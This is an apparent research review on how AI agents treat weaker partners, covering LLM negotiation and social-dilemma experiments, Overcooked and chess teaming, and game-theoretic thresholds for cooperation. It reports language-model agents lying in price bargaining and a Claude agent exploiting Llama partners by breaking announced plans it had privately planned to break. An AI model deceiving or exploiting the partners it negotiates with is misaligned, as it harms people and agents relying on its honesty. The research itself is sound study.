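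The gap nearly vanished in a game called Weakest Link, where each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. An agent that tricks a partner into making less effort lowers its own reward too, so lying is pointless. Average earnings differed by no more than 0.38 in any combination of models. The gaps were also modest, at most 0.62, in the public goods game and in a game where one player had to volunteer for the others' benefit. Shi and colleagues also describe the gaps in a fourth game, El Farol, as minimal, but their full results include one of 8.51.

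### When a gap is exploitation

In El Farol, each agent decides whether to go to a bar. An agent who goes gets 10 points if fewer than half the group are there and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent who stays home gets nothing. The table compares this game with three others, each played by one Claude and four Llamas, with Claude announcing first. In the fishing game, each agent takes up to five fish from a lake, which collapses if the group takes more than 15.

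| Game | Claude earns | Each Llama earns | Each Llama earns in an all-Llama group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 5.99 | 1.95 | 2.99 |
| El Farol | 7.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fishing | 3.58 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Weakest Link | 2.29 | 2.33 | 2.44 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude gained by making the Llamas pay for its meals, and each Llama earned about 1 point less than it would have in a group of only Llamas. This is exploitation by the definition used so far, because every agent would have earned 3.00 under mutual cooperation. The gap in El Farol was larger, but no Llama lost anything. Llamas nearly always stay at home, and Claude went to a bar that would otherwise have been empty. The Llamas could have averaged 4 points each by taking turns, but Claude took only one of the two places, so it did not keep them away. Similarly, in the fishing game, Claude caught fish that the Llamas would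 have left in the lake.

The definition is harder to apply to a sale, because it isn't clear what mutual cooperation would mean. Any price between the two limits makes both sides better off, and the total gain is the same at every such price. Zhu and colleagues treat the price that two equally strong agents would reach as fair. By this standard, the weak buyers and sellers lost out. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that stronger agents "can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". But the standard depends on which strong model is used, since two copies of another model might settle on a different price.

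If the test is whether an agent does better than it would with no deal, most of these agents pass. The bicycle owner who got $38 gained from the sale if the bicycle was worth less than that to them. The purchaser in the supplier experiment gained too, even at an index of 0.68. Only a deal beyond an agent's limit, such as a purchase over budget or a sale below cost, fails. The desert water seller's deal passes, which is why many people find the test too weak.

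A gap can also arise when no one tries to take advantage of anyone. In Project Deal, an Opus agent selling a participant's lab-grown ruby asked for $60, and several bidders pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked for $40 and came down to $35. Much of the seller's loss came from the Haiku agent's low opening price, and the buyer only bargained. If exploitation requires deliberately taking advantage of a weakness, the ruby's buyer probably did not exploit the seller, but the informed drone may have exploited its partner, which lost points through false reports.

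Establishing purpose is difficult, though. Shi and colleagues had each agent write a private plan before its announcement. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the deviations were already in the plan. This suggests intent, but a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Purpose is also a poor test for an agent trained by reward, which can learn to exploit partners because doing so increased its reward.

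### What each standard implies for training

If it is wrong to leave a partner with less than an equally skilled agent would have got, then training an agent on its own gains teaches it to do wrong. In a sale where only the price is negotiated, every extra dollar comes from the partner. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller this way, and the seller learned to open with high prices and to probe several buyers to find the more profitable ones. A different reward could discourage this, for example by including a penalty that grows as the index I moves away from 0.5. The trainer can calculate I in a simulation, where both sides' limits are known, but in a real sale the agent would have to estimate its partner's limit.

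Such a penalty would also make the agent worse at serving its own user. The cooperative agents in the book market were generous in ways that left the people they represented worse off. Lawyers face a similar conflict, and Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party. The weaker agent also does not always represent the poorer side, since a large company may use a cheap model to negotiate with a customer who has an expensive one.

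If any voluntary deal that beats no deal is acceptable, the agent only has to respect both sides' limits. Even its own limit can be hard to learn. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the part of the reward that measured gains was zero whether an agent walked away from a bad deal or accepted one. The model had learned to refuse bad deals in earlier training, and reinforcement learning weakened that habit. The paper proposes an explicit penalty for accepting a deal beyond the agent's own limit. To protect a weak partner, the penalty would also have to apply to deals beyond the partner's limit, since models like Qwen2.5-7B do not reliably protect themselves.

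A third possibility is for the trainer to judge the agent's methods rather than the price, penalising false claims and attempts to trick a partner into revealing secrets but otherwise letting the agent bargain as hard as it likes. Without such a penalty, training on gains may well encourage lying. Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to take a larger share. Lies were also often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying, for example, was 50.4% in price bargaining and 23.3% in negotiations with several issues. In a simulation, the trainer can easily detect many lies by comparing an agent's messages with what the agent knew. But a rule against lying would not help the seller of the ruby, whose agent asked for too little.

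Training the weaker agent to bargain better would help by any of these standards. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model acting as a buyer initially revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and its opening offers averaged 96% of the most it could pay. After reinforcement learning, it stopped revealing its limit and opened at 36%. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly trained a buyer that did well against stronger sellers than it had met in training. Neither reward gives the buyer an incentive to be more lenient with a weaker seller.

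## Training with partners of mixed skill: Capture the Flag, Overcooked and chess

When two agents share a reward, the stronger one cannot gain by exploiting the weaker, because anything that lowers its partner's reward also lowers its own. But it can still be a bad partner. If it has only played with experts, it may wait for help that never comes, or make a good move that its teammate can't follow up. The usual remedy is to train agents with varied partners, and the results depend heavily on whether some of those partners are unskilled.

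### A population learning Capture the Flag

Population-based training means training many agents together, drawing their partners from the group, and making modified copies of the better ones. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known early example, in which agents played Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams of two players compete, and a team scores a capture by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

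The result of a game is too rare a signal to learn from by itself. Each agent therefore also had an internal reward, a set of weights on 13 game events such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent. Training worked as follows:

1. The researchers started 30 agents, each with its own network, reward weights and learning settings.
2. For each game, they drew four agents from the population, favouring players of similar skill, and put them on a new random map.
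3. Each agent updated its policy to raise its own internal reward.
4. The researchers updated the agents' skill ratings from the results.
5. At intervals, they compared each agent with another from the population. An agent that did worse copied the other's network, reward weights and settings. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and at least 1,000 games passed before the next change.

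Reinforcement learning raised each agent's internal reward, while the copying favoured whichever reward weights and settings won games.

The ratings were Elo scores, as in chess. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, and if D is the difference between two teams' ratings, the first team's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Jaderberg and colleagues used this formula to decide which agent copied the other, by estimating how two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. They describe the threshold as a 70% chance of winning, though it is somewhat unclear whose chance they mean. On either reading, an agent would copy the other if it was at least 74 rating points behind. With two players per team, that gap makes D about 147, which gives the better team a 70% chance of winning.

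### How often strong agents met weak partners

The matchmaking favoured players of similar skill. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted the result of each game to be uncertain, because an agent learns little from a game it is sure to win or lose. This is sensible for training agents to win, but it meant that an expert seldom had a novice on its team. Some uneven games must still have occurred, because the matchmaking made even games more likely without guaranteeing them. The copying narrowed the range of skill further by replacing agents that fell behind. Agents had weak teammates early in training, but they were weak themselves then, and the population kept no old versions for them to meet later.

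The Capture the Flag agents coped with unfamiliar human teammates to some extent. Jaderberg and colleagues ran tournaments with 40 people who had played first-person games, assigning teams at random and not telling players whether their teammates were people or agents. Teams of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than teams of two agents. People beat a team of two agents only when paired with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

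Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met. The evidence is weak, because a strong agent might occasionally beat two opponents with little help from its teammate. The agents also had physical advantages over people. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% of people's.

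Two professional games testers also tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single fixed map, they were winning consistently after six hours because they had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice. As in Go, the weaker side did best when it could study a fixed opponent in a fixed setting.

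### Earlier versions as partners in Overcooked

Overcooked is a better test of working with a weaker partner because the two players have no opponents. In the version most researchers use, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. In narrow kitchens they can block each other, and in one kitchen a wall separates them, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other.

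*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this test. Agents trained without human data played very well with each other but "drastically worse" with a model that imitated human players. It suggests that agents trained together settle on conventions that a newcomer doesn't know. For example, if two cooks always go round the kitchen clockwise, neither learns what to do when a partner comes the other way.

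Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately, each by playing with copies of itself. The agents started from different random networks, so they could arrive at different conventions. The researchers kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final reward, and the finished one. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

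Strouse and colleagues trained other agents with only the finished versions as partners, to test how much the less skilled versions mattered. The table gives average deliveries per game across five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only | Finished versions only, but with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
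| New agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| New untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The networks in the last column varied in size and in whether they had memory. This variety helped, but much less than the earlier versions did. Variety in skill also mattered more than the number of partners. FCP trained with only 12 partners, taken from four training runs, made 8.4 deliveries with the model of human play, while the agent trained with 32 finished partners made 4.7.

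An untrained partner moves more or less at random, yet the pair still made 8.6 deliveries, only two fewer than when the FCP agent played with the model of human play. The FCP agent was presumably doing most of the tasks itself and getting around a partner that stood in its way. This suggests that it had learned to cope with a weak partner, which is useful but different from helping that partner contribute.

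Strouse and colleagues then ran a study in which 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. People delivered significantly more soups with FCP agents than with self-play agents (a difference of 12.3 standard errors) or agents trained with a model of human play (7.8 standard errors). Leaving out the earlier versions again made FCP much worse. Participants received 10 cents per soup and earned $6.74 on average, so they delivered about 67 soups over the 20 games with all kinds of partner.

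People also preferred FCP agents to all the others, although the preference over agents trained with a model of human play was barely significant (p = 0.047). The records of play point to some reasons. People often stood still, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with such agents may keep waiting for a person to move out of its way. In four of the five kitchens, the FCP agent spent more time moving than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck less. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that they were slower than their partners and liked the ones that let them hand over ingredients and plates.

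### Newer results, and what the partner wants

Later researchers have mostly looked for better training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on the play of simulated agents or people, then uses it to produce new partners. Other researchers have changed how the agent learns. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained an agent with two levels, where the upper level picks one of a few patterns of behaviour, such as going round the kitchen in one direction, and the lower level carries it out. The agent earns an extra reward when a pattern stays much the same across partners and is clearly distinct from the other patterns.

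They compared this method, PASD, with FCP and with an earlier two-level method, HiPT. All the agents trained with the same partners, including half-trained ones. The table gives average rewards, with each delivery worth 20. The partners of mixed skill ranged from beginners to finished agents, and none had appeared in training.

| Kitchen | FCP with partners of mixed skill | PASD with partners of mixed skill | FCP with a model of human play | PASD with a model of human play |
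|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 138 | 166 | 119 | 150 |
| Unequal rooms | 91 | 146 | 80 | 113 |
| Ring | 84 | 101 | 79 | 106 |
| Circuit with a counter | 51 | 57 | 38 | 44 |
| Separated cooks | 37 | 47 | 31 | 44 |

Ahmad and colleagues also tested PASD with people, comparing it only with HiPT. Based on the reported averages, the 19 participants who finished scored 30% to 75% higher with PASD, depending on the kitchen, though the paper's text gives a range of 22% to 47%. The study didn't include FCP, so it doesn't show how much better PASD would do than FCP with people.

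The cooks share a reward of 20 for each soup delivered, but Ahmad and colleagues describe changing the agent's reward in four of the five kitchens to guide learning. They gave the agent small rewards for handling onions and a penalty of 20 whenever its partner delivered a soup. The penalty cancelled the shared reward for the partner's deliveries, so the agent had a reason to deliver every soup itself. Doing so may well raise the pair's total when the partner is slow, but the total does not show whether the partner contributed or was pushed aside.

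A shared reward can also leave out what the partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quick to make and tomato soup takes many extra steps. Agents trained for reward make only onion soup, so an FCP agent never trains with a partner that does anything else. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it. To the agent, this person looks like an unskilled partner, because both do things that earn less reward. To fix this, the paper adds partners with various preferences to the training group, even when those preferences lower the score.

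### Partners that adapt

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to training with varied but fixed partners. An agent may learn a single policy that works tolerably with everyone, and so never learn to adapt. Real partners also change their behavior in response to the agent. A person who sees the agent heading for the onions may go for the dishes, while the agent is guessing what the person will do.

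Biswas and colleagues used a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each requiring one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen. The players must settle on the same recipe without communicating. The researchers began with simple fixed policies and trained a set of partners to adapt to them. They then froze the partners' networks and trained the main agent with these partners. The partners still adapted during play because their policies took account of what the other player had been doing. The main agent learned when to wait for its partner to choose and when to take the initiative. In a study with 25 people, it succeeded more often than agents trained by other methods, and people rated it as more responsive. However, the difficulty in this game is agreeing on a recipe, so the study provides little evidence about partners who are simply less skilled.

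### When an agent keeps track of a partner's ability

Whether an agent adapts to its partner's skill or just follows a robust routine depends partly on what it remembers. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* by examining the agents' networks. They trained agents in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A partner had to pause for one to nine steps after each action, and the pause could differ between the jobs. The agents had a memory, but no part of the reward or network was designed specifically to make them keep track of their partners. Unusually, the agents could also decide at any moment which job the partner did.

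After training, the agents usually gave a new partner the job it was faster at. Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifier was no better than chance at the start of a game and became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work. If, halfway through a game, a partner that was fast at serving replaced one that was fast at preparing, the agent's output recovered after it gave the new partner a different job.

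Some agents trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose the partner's job. Their memories contained much less information about the partner's speeds, less even than the memories of agents that had trained with only one partner. Agents therefore kept track of a partner's ability mainly when they could use the information, and training with varied partners was not enough on its own.

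This knowledge is probably useful for more than choosing the partner's job. In another test, the agents could see only the square they were standing on and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability and, by Mon-Williams and colleagues' description, could not be assigned any other job. Agents trained with varied partners still made 9.43 soups a game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. They may have learned to infer from missing ingredients that they needed to do more themselves.

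In Overcooked, the agent uses its knowledge to help both players, because both benefit from making more soup. Estimating a partner's weaknesses would also help an agent that gained from its partner's mistakes. The chess experiments include both uses.

### Chess with a weak teammate

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies chess partners that differ greatly in skill. The strong partner is Leela, an open-source program of the same type as AlphaZero, which plays far better than any human. The weak partner is Maia, which imitates human players. Most of the experiments use a version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100, who are better than only about 20% of players on a popular chess site.

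Each side in a game has one strong player and one weak one, and Hamade and colleagues use two formats:

- In tag team, a coin flip before each move decides which of the two makes it. They cannot consult each other.
- In hand and brain, which people also play, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with a piece of that type.

An ordinary chess program does badly in these formats because it assumes that a strong player will make all the following moves. It may sacrifice a piece for an attack that works only if the next five moves are all exact, and then Maia is chosen by coin flip to make the next move. Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong player that account for a weaker partner making some of the moves.

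The first, Tree, searches through possible continuations using Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. Because the search assumes that every player moves roughly like Maia, Tree tends to choose positions that Maia can handle. It uses no superhuman program.

Expector calculates the effect of a weak partner directly. In tag team, it considers the four possible results of the next two coin flips, uses models of the other players to predict what each would do, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it predicts how likely Maia is to make each move with each type of piece, and names the type with the best average result. It needs no training, but it needs a model of each player and a lot of computation.

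The third player, Attuned, is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It is the only one of the three that learns from playing in the new format, and the most like the agents in Overcooked.

Hamade and colleagues paired each of these with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of games these teams won, counting a draw as half a win. A score of 50% would mean the new player was as good a teammate as Leela.

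| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia in the strong player's role | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both formats while losing badly to it in ordinary chess, so being a good teammate is a separate ability from playing well. Being weaker or more like the partner is not enough either, since a team of two Maias lost heavily.

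### Helping one weak player and tricking the other

Every tag-team game also has a weak player on the opposing side, and the new players exploited that player. Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. The table shows the average loss per move, in percentage points, in Expector's tag-team games.

| Player | Expector's team | Leela's team |
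|---|---|---|
| Strong player | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Maia | 3.37 | 4.21 |

Expector's own moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but the Maia on its team lost 0.84 points less per move than the Maia on the other team, which more than offset this.

Part of the difference came from Expector's partner playing better and part from the opposing Maia playing worse. To separate these effects, Hamade and colleagues made one version of Expector that considered only the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but not plan for its partner. Another version assumed Leela would make every move for the other side, so it could help its partner but had no reason to set traps for a weak opponent. The first version won 62.5% and the second 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the full Expector, so setting traps for the opponents' weak player helped more than planning for its own. Hamade and colleagues suggest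 that setting traps is also easier, because the effect comes one move later and no other player moves in between.

Chess is zero-sum between the teams, so setting traps is legitimate. But both versions relied on the same knowledge of the mistakes Maia makes, and Expector used it to help or trap a weak player depending only on which team that player was on.

Overestimating a partner's skill seems to do less harm than underestimating it. When Hamade and colleagues replaced both weak players with a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900, the Tree built for the weaker Maia won only 41.5%. By contrast, all three players built for the 1900 version won at least 51% in tag team with the 1100 version. Hamade and colleagues think the players built for the weaker Maia took risks to exploit mistakes that the stronger one did not make.

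Expector also did fairly well with models of 23 individual people, although it had only a general model of players at about the same level. Its median score was 53.3%, and it did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. But the versions of Expector and Attuned built for Maia won only 44% when the weak players were a different kind of chess program, limited to about Maia's strength. They had learned to allow for the mistakes of players like Maia, and a partner of equal strength can make quite different ones. No people took part, so it is still unknown how well these players would work with a human teammate.

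### Language models in a divided maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested partners of unequal ability that had no training for the task. They prompted 32 language models to solve mazes on a 6×6 grid. Each of two agents received a copy of the maze with about half of the squares hidden, and together the copies showed everything. The agents had to agree on each move before making it and could talk as they liked for up to 50 turns. The score is

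(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go when the agents stop. If the route is eight steps long and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

Most of the models could solve these mazes alone, even when given the maze as two half-hidden copies, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs tended to decline the most. Some failures were very basic, as in a game between two copies of Grok 3 where one agent gave a square's row first and the other took it to be the column.

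When Davidson and colleagues paired a strong model with a weak one, the pair did worse than the strong model did with a copy of itself, even though the strong model could refuse any bad move. The results also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. On an eight-step route, those scores mean stopping about two steps short and about three steps short, respectively.

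The conversations suggest why. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system, gave the starting position, and asked for the information it was missing. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few steps instead of working out the whole maze. This adaptation made the pair perform worse. Grok 3 mini did better with weak partners, apparently because it challenged their mistakes. In one game, its partner wrongly rejected a move, and Grok 3 mini went back over what each of them could see until they agreed.

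Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message to a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. The pair did much better than two weak models on their own, although o3 had seen only half of the maze and could not have given away the solution. Bringing o3 in later, after two weak models had been talking for some time, helped less. A stronger partner can apparently help a weaker one a lot just by setting up the task clearly.

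The chess and maze scores measure different things, so comparing them does not show that training for weak partners works and prompting does not. In the maze experiment, Davidson and colleagues compared a mixed pair with two strong models. In chess, Hamade and colleagues compared two mixed pairs, so the 66.5% does not mean that Expector overcame the handicap of playing with Maia. A team of Expector and Maia would presumably still lose to Leela playing alone. The maze experiment also did not try training the models to work with weaker partners, and it used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

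### The same training with separate rewards

Partners in all of these games want the same result, or nearly the same, so a strong agent that works well with a weak partner shows that it can cooperate, but not that it would give anything up to do so. Strouse and colleagues give a related warning that FCP does not guarantee that an agent's policy fits its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare.

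Training with partners of mixed skill could even have the opposite effect in a social dilemma. In Overcooked, an agent learns from unskilled partners to carry on without much help, but in a social dilemma it could learn which partners it can safely exploit. Suppose FCP's second stage used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An untrained partner cooperates at random, whatever the agent does, so an agent trained on its own reward would learn to defect against it. If the group also contained partners that play tit-for-tat, the agent would do best by learning to tell the two kinds apart, cooperating with those that retaliate and exploiting those that don't.

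This is only a thought experiment, but some trained agents have behaved similarly. Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against a mixture of naive and learning-aware opponents, and these agents cooperated with one another but continued to exploit the naive ones. Other experiments with populations in social dilemmas have varied something other than ability. In McKee and colleagues' populations of 30, for example, the agents had the same abilities but differed in how they wanted rewards divided.

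Pairing an agent with a half-trained partner in Coins would test whether it holds back when it could take more. Such a test could be built from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which provides more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios in which trained agents meet players they have never seen. Most of the games are neither purely cooperative nor purely competitive, and they include versions of Coins, Cleanup, Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and are outnumbered by unfamiliar players in others. Some scenarios in the collection's version of Overcooked already use a half-trained partner, but the players share a reward, so those scenarios test ability again.

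The scoring would also have to change. Melting Pot's main measure is the average reward of the agents being tested, excluding the players they meet. In Coins, an agent that exploits a cooperative partner would rank above one that cooperates, because the partner's losses would not count. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that tests of whether agents are suitable for practical use should also measure the other players' rewards and how evenly any harm or benefit is spread among them. They treat this as a secondary measure, but it is the one that matters for a weaker partner.

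## What protects a partner that cannot retaliate

An agent can make exploiting it unprofitable by retaliating, as tit-for-tat does and as some language models learned to do in Trust and Split. But retaliation requires leverage, as *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) points out. The agent must be able to withhold something its partner needs or penalize its partner, and a much weaker agent may be unable to do either.

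### The retaliation threshold

Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. No harsher response is possible in this game. An agent that always cooperates can expect

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate or, equivalently, the chance that there will be another round. An agent that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

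γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the gain from defecting once. The denominator is how much worse a defector does when its partner stops cooperating, so it measures the partner's leverage.

Suppose T = 5 and R = 3 for both agents, and the stronger agent gets better at managing without its partner, which raises its payoff from mutual defection.

| Stronger agent's P | Its gain per round from mutual cooperation | Threshold for γ | Average length of game needed |
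|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | endless |

If the weaker agent's P stays at 1, its threshold stays at 0.50. When the stronger agent's P is 2.8 and cooperation breaks down, the weaker agent loses 2 points a round and the stronger one loses only 0.2.

At P = 3, the stronger agent no longer prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the condition R > P fails and the game is no longer a social dilemma for it. A patient agent can keep cooperating until P is very close to 3. With γ = 0.99, the standard value in Gathering and Wolfpack, the threat of retaliation would in theory deter defection until P reached about 2.98. Cooperation could therefore look stable even as the stronger agent came to need it less.

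The weaker agent could still offer better terms. At P = 3 it gains 2 points a round from cooperation, so it could give the stronger agent 1 point after each round in which both cooperate. Cooperation would then again be possible for patient agents, with the weaker agent getting 2 points a round and the stronger agent 4, but the weaker agent would have given up half of its gain.

Many experiments can't show what happens when the stronger agent gains nothing from cooperation, because their definitions of a social dilemma exclude that case. Leibo and colleagues require the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) to exceed the payoff from mutual defection (P), and Demir and colleagues require both agents to face the dilemma even when their payoffs differ. Success in such games shows only that a training method works between agents that both benefit from cooperating. A direct test of the excluded case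 would raise the stronger agent's payoff from mutual defection above its payoff from mutual cooperation and leave all other payoffs unchanged.

Meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation either. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that learning agents often fail to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners defected in a game where the threshold is only 0.5. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), whether two learners cooperate depends on their learning rate as well as their discount rate.

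### Unequal power in evolving populations

Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, found a similar threshold in an evolutionary model, where individuals do not learn but strategies that earn more spread. Each individual either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Cooperating costs c and benefits the partner, by (1 + α)b if the cooperator is powerful and (1 − α)b if it is weak. The powerful individual therefore gives more than it receives, and α measures the asymmetry. Tit-for-tat is stable if the chance of another round exceeds

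c/((1 − α)b).

This is the powerful individual's retaliation threshold when P = 0. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 between equals and 0.8 at α = 0.5. It reaches 1 at α = 0.6 because the benefit the powerful individual receives only just covers its cost. The weak individual's threshold falls as α rises, so the powerful individual is the first to have a reason to defect.

The same threshold applies in the snowdrift game, a version of Chicken in which two people need a road cleared and either can do all the work. In simulations of both games, cooperation became rarer as power became less equal.

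Colnaghi and colleagues also let individuals be powerful in one relationship and weak in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, treating strong and weak partners differently almost never gave an advantage. In the snowdrift game, when repeated encounters were not too likely, the most successful strategy cooperated with equals and stronger partners but defected against weaker ones, leaving the weaker partner to do all the work. The burden evens out in the model because everyone is weak equally often, but if the difference in power were lasting, the same individuals would do the work every time.

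Colnaghi and colleagues cite experiments with people that fit the main result. Players with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, while those with more to gain were more likely to start cooperating and less likely to defect in return when their partner defected.

### When some inequality helps

Inequality can also make cooperation easier if it gives more leverage to the right player. Hauser and colleagues studied a repeated public goods game in which players differ in their endowment e, which they receive every round, and in their productivity r, by which the game multiplies their contributions. The players share the result equally. With two players, both can keep contributing everything only if, for each player i and partner j,

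γ ≥ (2 − r_i)e_i / (r_j e_j).

The table applies this formula to the five conditions of their experiment with people. Either both players had a productivity of 1.6, or one had 1.9 and the other 1.3. Where endowments differed, one was three times the other.

| Condition | Threshold for full cooperation | Player with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 0.25 | Neither |
| Unequal endowments only | 0.75 | The richer |
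| Unequal productivity only | 0.37 | The less productive |
| More productive player is richer | 0.23 | The richer |
| Less productive player is richer | 1.11 (impossible) | The richer |

The less productive player gets less back from each coin it contributes, so it is more tempted to keep its coins. A smaller endowment leaves it less to keep and its partner more to withhold. The threshold is lowest, at about 0.17, when the more productive player has 2.2 times the other's endowment.

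Suppose the players in the last condition receive 36 and 12 coins. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 34.8. The richer player would have 36 if nobody contributed, so full cooperation leaves it worse off. The same is true of the stronger agent once its P has risen above 3.

Hauser and colleagues had 436 people play in pairs. The pairs gained most when the more productive player was richer, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player was richer. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang confirmed this ranking with 550 students in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026). Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds when the more productive player was richer, compared with 18.3% when the less productive player was richer.

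Even in that last condition, the students contributed about 55% of their coins. Partial cooperation may explain this. If the richer player only matches the poorer one's 12 coins, the richer player ends the round with 43.2 coins and the poorer with 19.2, and both do better than with no contributions. Hauser and colleagues often saw richer players do this. The weaker player had enough leverage to get a contribution as large as its own, but not a proportional one.

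The benefit of unequal endowments disappeared when contributions counted only if they reached a target. Pairs with unequal endowments then did worse whichever player was more productive, probably because they disagreed about who should give how much.

Hauser and colleagues also prove that full cooperation is impossible when one player holds nearly all the endowment, because the others have too little to withhold. Yet in some games the best arrangement gives one player no endowment at all. That player has no leverage but still receives an equal share of what the others produce, because they cannot exclude it under the rules.

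### Rich and poor learners facing a shared risk

A stronger agent may also protect a weaker one because the same disaster threatens both. In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) trained populations of 200 naive learners in a game with this kind of shared risk. In each round, six randomly chosen agents each contribute either a tenth of their wealth or nothing. If the total falls short of a target, then with some probability all six lose 70% of what they have left. In the unequal population, a fifth of the agents held half the wealth, so each rich agent had four times as much as a poor one.

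The poor agents could not punish anyone, and the rich agents were not rewarded for the poor agents' welfare. Rich agents still contributed 60–80% of the time, compared with 40–50% for poor agents. A rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target, compared with about 20% for a poor agent's, so it often determines whether the rich agent keeps its own wealth.

Only poor agents with a rich agent in their group had this protection. One rich and one poor contributor are enough to meet the target, but a group of six poor agents needs five contributors. About a quarter of groups had no rich member, and 95.5% of these groups failed when the risk of disaster was 30%.

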